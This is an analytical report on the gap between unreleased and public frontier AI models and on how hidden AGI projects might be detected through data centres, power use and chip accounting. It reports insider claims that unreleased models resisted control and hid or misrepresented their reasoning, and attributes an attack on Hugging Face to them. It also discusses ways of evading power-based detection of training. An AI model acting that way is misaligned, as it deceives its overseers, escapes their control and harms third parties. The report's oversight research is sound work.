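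An impressive result can also depend as much on spending as on the model. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had taken the same route he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already following with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. He and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster is right about the route, people with other tools were fairly close behind, and OpenAI may have finished first partly because it could spend so much.

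### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He didn't specify the version of Claude in his note, but later reports, including International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describe it as internal. Maier writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong.

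Independent mathematicians have confirmed this proof as far as machine checking allows. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

The main danger with a proof of this kind is that the code may prove something other than what its author claims. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument. The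 Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checks on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other successful checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says the machine check is as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge says his argument also proves a more general version.

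Understanding the proof will take much longer. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, head of mathematics at Rutgers University, said he didn't understand it yet. By early December no journal had published a version that people could read, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not decided whether to award it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

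The proof is unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because Anthropic can't have faked a result that strangers checked on their own machines. It is weaker evidence of a lead over the released models, because Alpöge, a serious number theorist, directed the work towards a promising approach before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced" him near the end. Measuring the lead would require giving a released model the same problem, an equally good mathematician and the same amount of compute.

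Mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem too. Understanding AI also warns that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

The proof shows how badly people can misjudge what is coming. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. Anthropic had more information, and it was wrong too. In August it said it was working on the hypothesis with Claude but didn't expect its methods to lead to a proof.

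### What insiders told Axios

The broadest claim about the current gap comes from people who work with the models or know those who do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

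An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies neither confirm nor deny that their internal models are far more powerful than the public ones.

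Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they took a risk by talking. But they are a small part of the two companies' workforce, and people frightened by a model are probably more likely to call a journalist than people who find it a modest improvement. Their accounts may not be independent either, since ten people who heard about the same test in the same meeting are all reporting one piece of evidence. Readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves, and some of the people who described the debates worked outside the two companies.

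"Far more powerful" is also vague. Mills gives no test scores, so the phrase could describe a lead like the one Mythos had in software engineering or a much larger one. Both companies had released new flagship models in the previous 15 days, which suggests that the phrase means more than the usual wait before a launch, though some sources may have spoken to her earlier. The mathematics results make the claim more believable, at least in that field. But Mills reports that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so even her alarming account doesn't describe a hidden superintelligence.

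### How outsiders find out, and what they miss

The Mythos leak exposed drafts of a launch announcement. A company writes those only for a model it plans to launch, so the same accident would probably have revealed nothing about a model meant only for internal use. Rumours about GPT-6.2 Astra also appeared shortly before its release, when more employees and testers would have known about it. Leaks therefore tend to reveal models that the public was about to hear of, which makes the gaps between unreleased and public models look short.

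Incident reports reveal a different set of unreleased models. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outsiders learned about these models because the victim was another company, which had its own reasons to disclose the attack. When a model stays inside its test environment or misbehaves only on its developer's computers, there is no outside victim to report it. Someone who knew about unreleased models only from incidents would probably overestimate how dangerous they are and underestimate how many there are.

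System cards contain the most detail, but developers decide when to publish them and which tests to include. Anthropic's card for Mythos was unusual because it described a model that most people couldn't use. Outside evaluators sometimes see models earlier, though they may not be free to publish what they find.

Announced results leave out the failures. Willison (2026) noticed this about the August results. OpenAI put the cost at about $2,000 in computing for each problem, but it didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The October release was better in this respect. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 families answered one of them, the success rate would be about 9%:

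372 / 4,000 ≈ 0.093

That figure is rough because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. It would still be remarkable for research problems, but less impressive than a list of successes suggests. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the model's name. Nobody could therefore give a released model the same instructions and compare the results.

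### The incentive to exaggerate

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A few errors in such a large collection don't suggest dishonesty, but OpenAI staff have overstated results before. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had actually found existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI also claimed that an internal model had solved six of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof, then reduced the claim to five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

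Outsiders could check the claims in these cases, and somebody quickly corrected them. They can't check an executive's claim to investors that an internal model is astonishing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out that results in research-level mathematics make it seem more likely that a company is close to AGI, which could help OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

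Anthropic's share sale fits this explanation less well. Alpöge told the company's chief executive about the proof on the Sunday before the shares began trading, when the news could have been excellent advertising. He published it that Friday, the day after trading began, and suggested that he had waited for the sale. Legal limits on what a company can say around a share sale may explain the delay.

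Companies can also have reasons to understate what their unreleased models can do. The AI Futures Project predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep quiet for fear of a public backlash, a shutdown or faster competitors. A company could exaggerate a mathematical result to impress investors and still hide how much of its research a model can do, so outsiders shouldn't discount every claim by the same amount.

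### Why a finished model may not be released

Many of the delays in the table had little to do with secrecy. Of the 74 days between the Mythos leak and the release of Fable 5, 63 came after Anthropic had announced the model and published its scores. According to the leaked drafts, Anthropic wanted to start with a small group that would evaluate the model's uses in cybersecurity, because models like it could exploit security flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Google likewise gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first. With GPT-6.1 Astra, testing apparently revealed a fault serious enough to stop the release.

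Cost was another reason, because a model can work and still be too expensive to attract many customers. The drafts described Mythos as very expensive for Anthropic to serve and for customers to use, and the company wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release.

R&D World argues that scarce compute probably influenced Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos. Anthropic's chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% availability), and the company had just stopped customers from using their subscriptions with some outside software. OpenAI was also short of chips. In March it closed its video product, Sora, and said it needed the chips for other work, including an unreleased model codenamed Spud. These facts fit a shortage, but R&D World is inferring Anthropic's motive from them.

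High costs and scarce chips limit customers' access to a model much more than employees' access. A company that lacks the money or chips to offer a model to millions of people may easily have enough to run it for a few thousand employees.

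## Could a group that nobody has heard of build AGI?

An unknown group would need chips, researchers, money and data, just as the known companies do. It would need a great deal of each if it scaled up the methods those companies use. The group could be small if it found a way to reach AGI with far less compute, but nobody knows whether such a way exists.

### Scaling up present methods

The best-known developers don't use most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were probably running by then, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38–51% of the chips running. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to rank posts and adverts.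 Smaller AI companies and developers of models for images, biology and robotics use some of the rest. Epoch AI calls these numbers tentative, but others were clearly using several million H100-equivalents.

A hidden group with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 1% of the running total. OpenAI had about that much at the end of 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4. At $2 per chip-hour, renting it for a year would cost about $1.75 billion:

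100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion

But by the end of 2025, OpenAI had 17 times as much. The group could probably repeat the work of 2023, but it would struggle to keep up with the leaders.

It would also have to outbid the companies already using the chips. By May 2026, rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI (now SpaceXAI) up to $15 billion a year for one data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. The share of compute left for outsiders may also shrink. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

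Researchers may be scarcer than chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, estimates the number of frontier AI researchers from the contributors that companies name when they release a model. OpenAI named 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Three Chinese developers named 544 between them. The commentary raises the total of 2,708 to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list, such as Anthropic. It estimates that the group that matters most numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, who was running Amazon's AGI laboratory in 2025, thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

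Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, prefers an estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of people relevant to frontier development. These numbers don't really conflict, because a person can contribute to a model without being able to lead the work. Luan was also counting only people he would trust, and an unknown group might do well with people he had never met. But if it needed 30 people from a pool of 150, it would have to recruit a fifth of them without their colleagues working out why they had left.

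AI systems could make it easier for an unknown group to build AGI. Scher expects them to do a large share of AI research within several years, and software is much easier to copy than a researcher. But an unknown group could use only models that others had released, while its known rivals could also use their own unreleased models.

Data is a smaller obstacle at the start, because anyone can collect text from the web. Later training needs more specialised data, which companies keep private along with their methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that this secrecy could slow smaller developers considerably, although they would still catch up eventually if the field as a whole kept sharing some progress.

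Staying close behind the leading AI developers costs much less than being one of them. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute in a year. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was more than ten times that of the two companies combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best open models were only about four months behind the leaders' models in May 2026. A hidden group with a few hundred million dollars might stay about as close, partly by distilling the leaders' models. It would then reach AGI after the leaders, and perhaps not at all if they kept their AGI internal.

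### Finding a method that needs less compute

A better method could let a group succeed with far fewer chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute people had needed to find such improvements. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

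About half of the 36 would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. The transformer is one example. Google's researchers trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight older chips, using about 4 × 10^19 operations in all. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do that in 28 hours.

Finding an idea usually takes more experiments than end up in the paper. Barnett couldn't count failed attempts, later tests at larger scale or anything that closed companies had kept secret. He also left out the training that follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But researchers with few chips would probably waste less compute. The compute used to develop new ideas has been growing. If the trend continued until 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, still 10 to 100 times fewer than developers used to train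 frontier models in 2025.

The 36 innovations came from many teams over about ten years, 29 from companies and seven from universities, so the result does not show that one small group could have made half of the progress. A small unknown group could plausibly have found one or two, but it would have learned the rest from other people's papers. Meta and DeepSeek also needed far more than eight chips to turn these ideas into competitive models.

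Some ideas are also much more useful to a group with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small transformer, one at a time and then together, to see how much each had contributed. Most features made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested features and the switch to the transformer made training only about eight times as efficient at small scale.

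To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models improved. They then extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added about 2.6:

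352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two innovations whose value changes with scale account for 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. Scher cites the work as showing that "several" of the most important innovations depend on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues identify only these two. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. They didn't test improvements in data or the reinforcement learning that has become so important since 2023.

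Both studies include the transformer, one as an idea that a few researchers could test on one machine and the other as the idea that gained most from scale. These findings are compatible, because a small group can find an important idea even if a group with more compute usually gets more out of it. For past ideas, that disadvantage is smaller than it sounds, because a small group today could reach the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Eight H100s at 40% of their rated speed could perform the necessary 1.3 × 10^22 operations in about seven weeks. But the leaders' runs are far larger, and the next important idea may show its value only at that scale.

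Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for how to split a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The rule put too little into data, partly because it was based on models that were too small. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with experiments that took about 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimate, which would take eight H100s about a year. A group that could only run small tests might reject its best idea or spend years on a bad one.

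*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a simple model of an extreme case, in which better algorithms are useless without more compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI's capability is the square of whichever is smaller, the quality of its algorithms (A) or its training compute (T). With A = 10 and T = 5, capability is 25. Doubling A changes nothing, because compute is the limit, but doubling T as well raises capability to 100. If AI worked like this, a brilliant group with few chips could not build AGI.

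But according to the same analysis, developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale *because* they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that work best on a handful of chips. Barnett likewise expects a shortage of compute to push researchers towards methods that need less of it. The past ten years therefore don't rule out a route to AGI that uses little compute, since so few well-funded people have looked for one.

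It does give an idea of how far ahead a small group would have to be. The compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. If a group has g times less compute than a leader, it needs a method g times as efficient to match it, which equals this many years of the whole field's progress:

years = ln(g) / ln(3)

OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. If a hidden group used the same share of its compute for final runs, it would need:

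| Hidden group's compute | Efficiency needed, compared with OpenAI | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 9 times | 2 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 870 times | 6 |
| 8 H100-equivalents | 109,000 times | 11 |

The group would need this lead on top of knowing everything the leaders know, including their secrets. A two-year lead is large but not absurd, since GCHQ had one at least that long in cryptography. An 11-year lead in a field this crowded would be astonishing unless it came from a completely different approach. There is some reason to think such an approach could exist, since people learn from far less data than today's models need. Much more efficient learning is therefore possible in principle, but that doesn't mean anybody is close to programming it.

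### What surveys of AGI projects found

Several researchers have tried to list everyone working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first such list made for policy questions, and it found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. About half belonged to private companies. The largest project had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, and the four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss-based brain-modelling projects.

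These lists are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic and xAI, two of the five developers with the most compute in 2025, didn't exist when Fitzgerald and colleagues finished theirs.

For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched company and software databases and took suggestions from readers. They concluded that 70 projects had been active in 2017, so Baum's survey had missed at least 25 of them. Those projects were small or obscure, and none needed to be hiding to be missed.

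That miss rate only applies to projects that leave something for a search to find, so it can't be used to estimate how many projects remain unknown. Both surveys relied on publications, websites and news articles, mostly in English. They would miss a project with no publications, website or news coverage, however careful the search. Fitzgerald and colleagues call their total a lower bound for this reason.

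They also found many organisations that claimed to work on AGI but showed no other sign of doing so, and counted them separately. Some may have been hiding their work, but most had probably done little.

### Quiet start-ups

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the best-known company of this kind. Its existence and goal are public, and only its research and models are secret. It never planned to release an early product, so the lack of one is almost no evidence of whether it has found something important or is stuck.

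A start-up with $3 billion to spend on chips at $2 an hour each could rent about 170,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That would allow serious research, but OpenAI had ten times as much compute at the end of 2025. To win, the start-up would need better ideas as well as good funding. A founder's reputation makes it somewhat more believable that the start-up has those ideas, but investors have to judge the founder partly because they can't compare the company's model with anyone else's.

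An unknown start-up would have a harder time. Famous founders can raise billions without a product, while unknown ones usually need to show investors something. An unannounced company with a very rich backer could avoid that problem, but it would still have to hire from the same small pool of researchers.

### State programmes in the United States and China

Governments have the money for a covert AGI project and experience of keeping large programmes secret. Most public documents about a state AGI programme, however, are proposals, and the three described here do not show that one exists. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, discusses what an American project would involve. *AI Governance to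 Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US national project as one of four possible futures and argues against it.

The commission's call is, if anything, weak evidence that there was no such programme in 2024, since people rarely ask a government to start something they know it is already doing. But the commission might not have known about one, just as Congress didn't in the 1940s.

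Fitzgerald and colleagues searched public sources for AGI projects and found 72. Nine had military connections, mostly through funding for basic research at universities, and none was a large government project. They took this to suggest that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage in 2020. That conclusion goes too far, because governments would hide such a project from public sources. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which made AI a national priority.

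The evidence on China is even weaker. Fitzgerald and colleagues found five projects based there and six more that operated in both China and the United States, but they searched in English, which is a poor way to find Chinese projects. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have named several hundred contributors to their models, so China has people who could staff a state programme. The missile gap is a reason not to treat that ability as evidence that such a programme exists.

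In either country, a government would probably do better to take over or work with a known company than to start from nothing, because the companies already have the researchers and the chips. Barnett and Scher ask how an American project would absorb existing ones. A covert state programme might therefore consist of secret work at a well-known company.

### A closed team inside a known company

A secret team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have by far the easiest start. If OpenAI's leaders gave such a team a tenth of the research compute the company had at the end of 2025, the team would have 87,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody outside the company would notice. According to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. A team of 50 would be about 1% of the 4,500.

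People who worry about secret AGI development mostly have an intelligence explosion in mind, a period in which AI systems do AI research so well that their abilities grow extremely fast. A company might keep that quiet for fear of a backlash or a government takeover. Secrecy could also become easier then, because AI systems would do most of the work. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could read every message those workers sent and erase their memories. Other employees might see only their own part of the work. The company could keep selling weaker models to fund the project.

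This plan assumes that the AI workers do what the company wants. If they were as hard to control as the unreleased models that insiders described to Axios, they could reveal the secret by accident.

Secrecy would also be harder for a company that needs its customers' conversations to train its best models. This seems less of a problem if AI systems can learn mainly from research tasks inside the company, which don't require customers. Investors are another reason to work in the open, since they want to see growth, but a company with large sales from its older models depends less on impressing them.

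Foreign intelligence agencies might find out about a secret AGI project, which weakens the argument for using secrecy to keep the work from a rival state. The company could still want to hide it from the public and its competitors.

Leaks are a more serious obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI can't rely on people to keep quiet today, since so many talked to Axios. A smaller team with more AI workers would have fewer people who could talk, but reorganising a company around such a team would take time, and many employees might resist. Even if someone did leak, the public could dismiss a true claim as hype, because AI companies and their staff have made so many dramatic ones, unless the leaker brought documents or results that others could check. If the rapid progress lasted only a few months, outsiders might still be arguing about the leak when it ended.

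Such an explosion may also never happen. Better AI might bring smaller and smaller benefits, or several companies might improve at about the same rate, leaving none with much to hide. A secret intelligence explosion therefore seems less likely than not, but more plausible than an outsider overtaking everyone, because a known company already has what it would need.

### A small independent group

A handful of academics or engineers could work on AGI without anyone noticing. Scher expects groups like this to make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if they make any at all. Sixteen H100 GPUs cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, which a few well-paid engineers could afford.

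With present methods, the group couldn't do much with those chips. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations under the draft treaty's assumptions, which are optimistic about how efficiently a small group would use its chips. At that rate, the group would need about 60 years to complete the run in the earlier example, which used 10,000 H100s for 90 days. To finish it in two years, they would need a method 30 times as efficient, and that run would be small by the standards of 2026.

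The group would have to find an idea that the large companies had missed and recognise its value from small experiments. It would then need many more chips, unless the idea was so good that the group could build AGI without them. To get more chips, it would have to convince investors or a large company, who would then know about the work. If it didn't need them, it could stay hidden until it built AGI. Nobody can rule out that such a good idea exists, but there is no evidence that anyone has found one.

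## What traces would a hidden project leave, and who could find them?

A group with sixteen chips leaves almost no trace. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The building and hardware would cost about $3.8 billion, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres. The project would also need builders, suppliers and researchers. Neighbours, power companies, banks, former colleagues and foreign intelligence agencies could each notice something, but most of what they saw would look like ordinary business.

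### Buildings and cooling plant

Chips give off a lot of heat, so a large AI data centre usually has cooling equipment around it or on its roof. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Anyone can look for them in satellite pictures. Free ones from Sentinel-2 show when builders clear land and put on roofs, and commercial ones are sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

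The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so roughly how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 MW. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

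Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a tip, such as a news story or company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked there for newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already identified an Amazon site in Indiana. They wouldn't have known which county to search for a project that nobody had written about.

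Local residents can sometimes find a data centre site from paperwork before construction starts. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application may include the address, the owner and blueprints. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* suggests looking for requests to rezone large plots near major power lines. It also warns that council documents may use terms such as "data processing" instead of "data centre".

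By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international limits on AI, reported 15% for an earlier version of the database. But neither figure measures how well outsiders can find hidden sites. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, whose owners generally aren't hiding them, and it hasn't yet catalogued every site it could.

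Epoch AI also says that it probably misses many sites below 100 MW. Even when it has mapped a site completely, it may not know who is using the chips, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. Overhead images would not reveal a closed team inside a known company, since its building would already be on the map.

### Electricity

A data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much more by day. The power company can see this in its records, which a government can demand. Journalists and the public usually can't see those records, although some grid operators publish their plans for large new customers.

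A power company can easily notice a constant demand for 10 MW, but this doesn't prove that the customer runs AI chips. Paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW. Power records can therefore give investigators a list of places to check, and they could compare it with satellite pictures.

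Inspectors with access to a site can learn much more from a power meter. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. A site that serves customers has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the site's main supply could detect the rhythm of training.

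The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. One slow or overheating chip delays all the others, so each cycle takes a slightly different time. Kimpson and colleagues modelled the length of cycle i, in seconds, as:

T_i = 1 / (f × g_i × (1 + ξ_i))

Here f is the run's usual frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second. The factor g_i drifts slowly around 1, and ξ_i is a small random error that changes with every cycle. A test that looks for one fixed frequency fails once g_i has drifted far enough. Kimpson and colleagues instead tracked the changing frequency with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

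In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second. The most effective of eight disguises tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small-scale tests, a developer using that disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

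The five-minute alarms can't simply be added up over a day. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at a 1% false-alarm rate an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. For the whole-day test, Kimpson and colleagues allowed a false alarm in only 0.1% of runs.

These results are promising, but the power data came from a model, not a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The method wouldn't help find an unknown data centre, because someone must first locate the site and get permission to install a meter. It is mainly useful for checking a data centre whose owner says it only serves customers.

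### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten compared what a data centre of each size would look like from outside:

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Power use | Cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
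| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look odd. The cooling for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would look ordinary, and a site with 100 would fit entirely in a 12-metre container.

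Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. That limit rests on a single open analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed the four below, the largest of which used 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public knows about.

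Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. This may be why Epoch AI expects to miss sites of up to 100 MW, ten times the limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give.

More efficient chips also make the limit less useful. By Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet, 10 MW powered about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 9,000 in 2025. If chips keep improving, the smallest building that can be found will contain more compute each year.

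All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They admit they haven't studied concealment in much depth. Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, also lowers the chance of detection because each site can be smaller.

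A site near the 10,000 limit would have only about 1% of the research compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so it couldn't keep up without a much better method. But small algorithmic experiments need so few chips that Scher considers the clusters that run them effectively undetectable.

### Counting the chips

Instead of searching for buildings, an investigator can add up all the AI chips sold and see how many have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025:

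| Owner | Chips, in millions |
|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google has 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million.

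Most AI chips are easy to trace because a few companies buy so many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates each company's share by combining what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending. For example, Nvidia said that its top five customers provided a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026.

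Some owners reveal enough for a more direct check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates uses the case of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity:

290 million watts / 197,000 chips ≈ 1,472 watts per chip

That is close to what an H100 needs once the rest of its server and other equipment are included, which is good evidence of the kind of chip CoreWeave had bought.

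This leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last two groups. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace all but about a million of them, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. However, the million is their judgement rather than a calculated figure, and elsewhere they say that anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

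A hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be 57% as big as OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, which was about 1.74 million. Since OpenAI used about half of its chips to serve customers, a hidden project without customers could have more compute for research than OpenAI did. But one buyer would have to own all the missing chips, and they are much more likely to be spread among many small cloud companies, universities and other businesses that nobody has tried to list. Tesla alone had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

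Errors in the accounts can also be as large as the missing million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for April 2026 records that Epoch had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" group, so about a million H100-equivalents that Oracle owned appeared to have no listed owner. If the world's compute tripled in 2026 and the unexplained share stayed at 5%, the missing million would grow to about 3 million by the end of the year.

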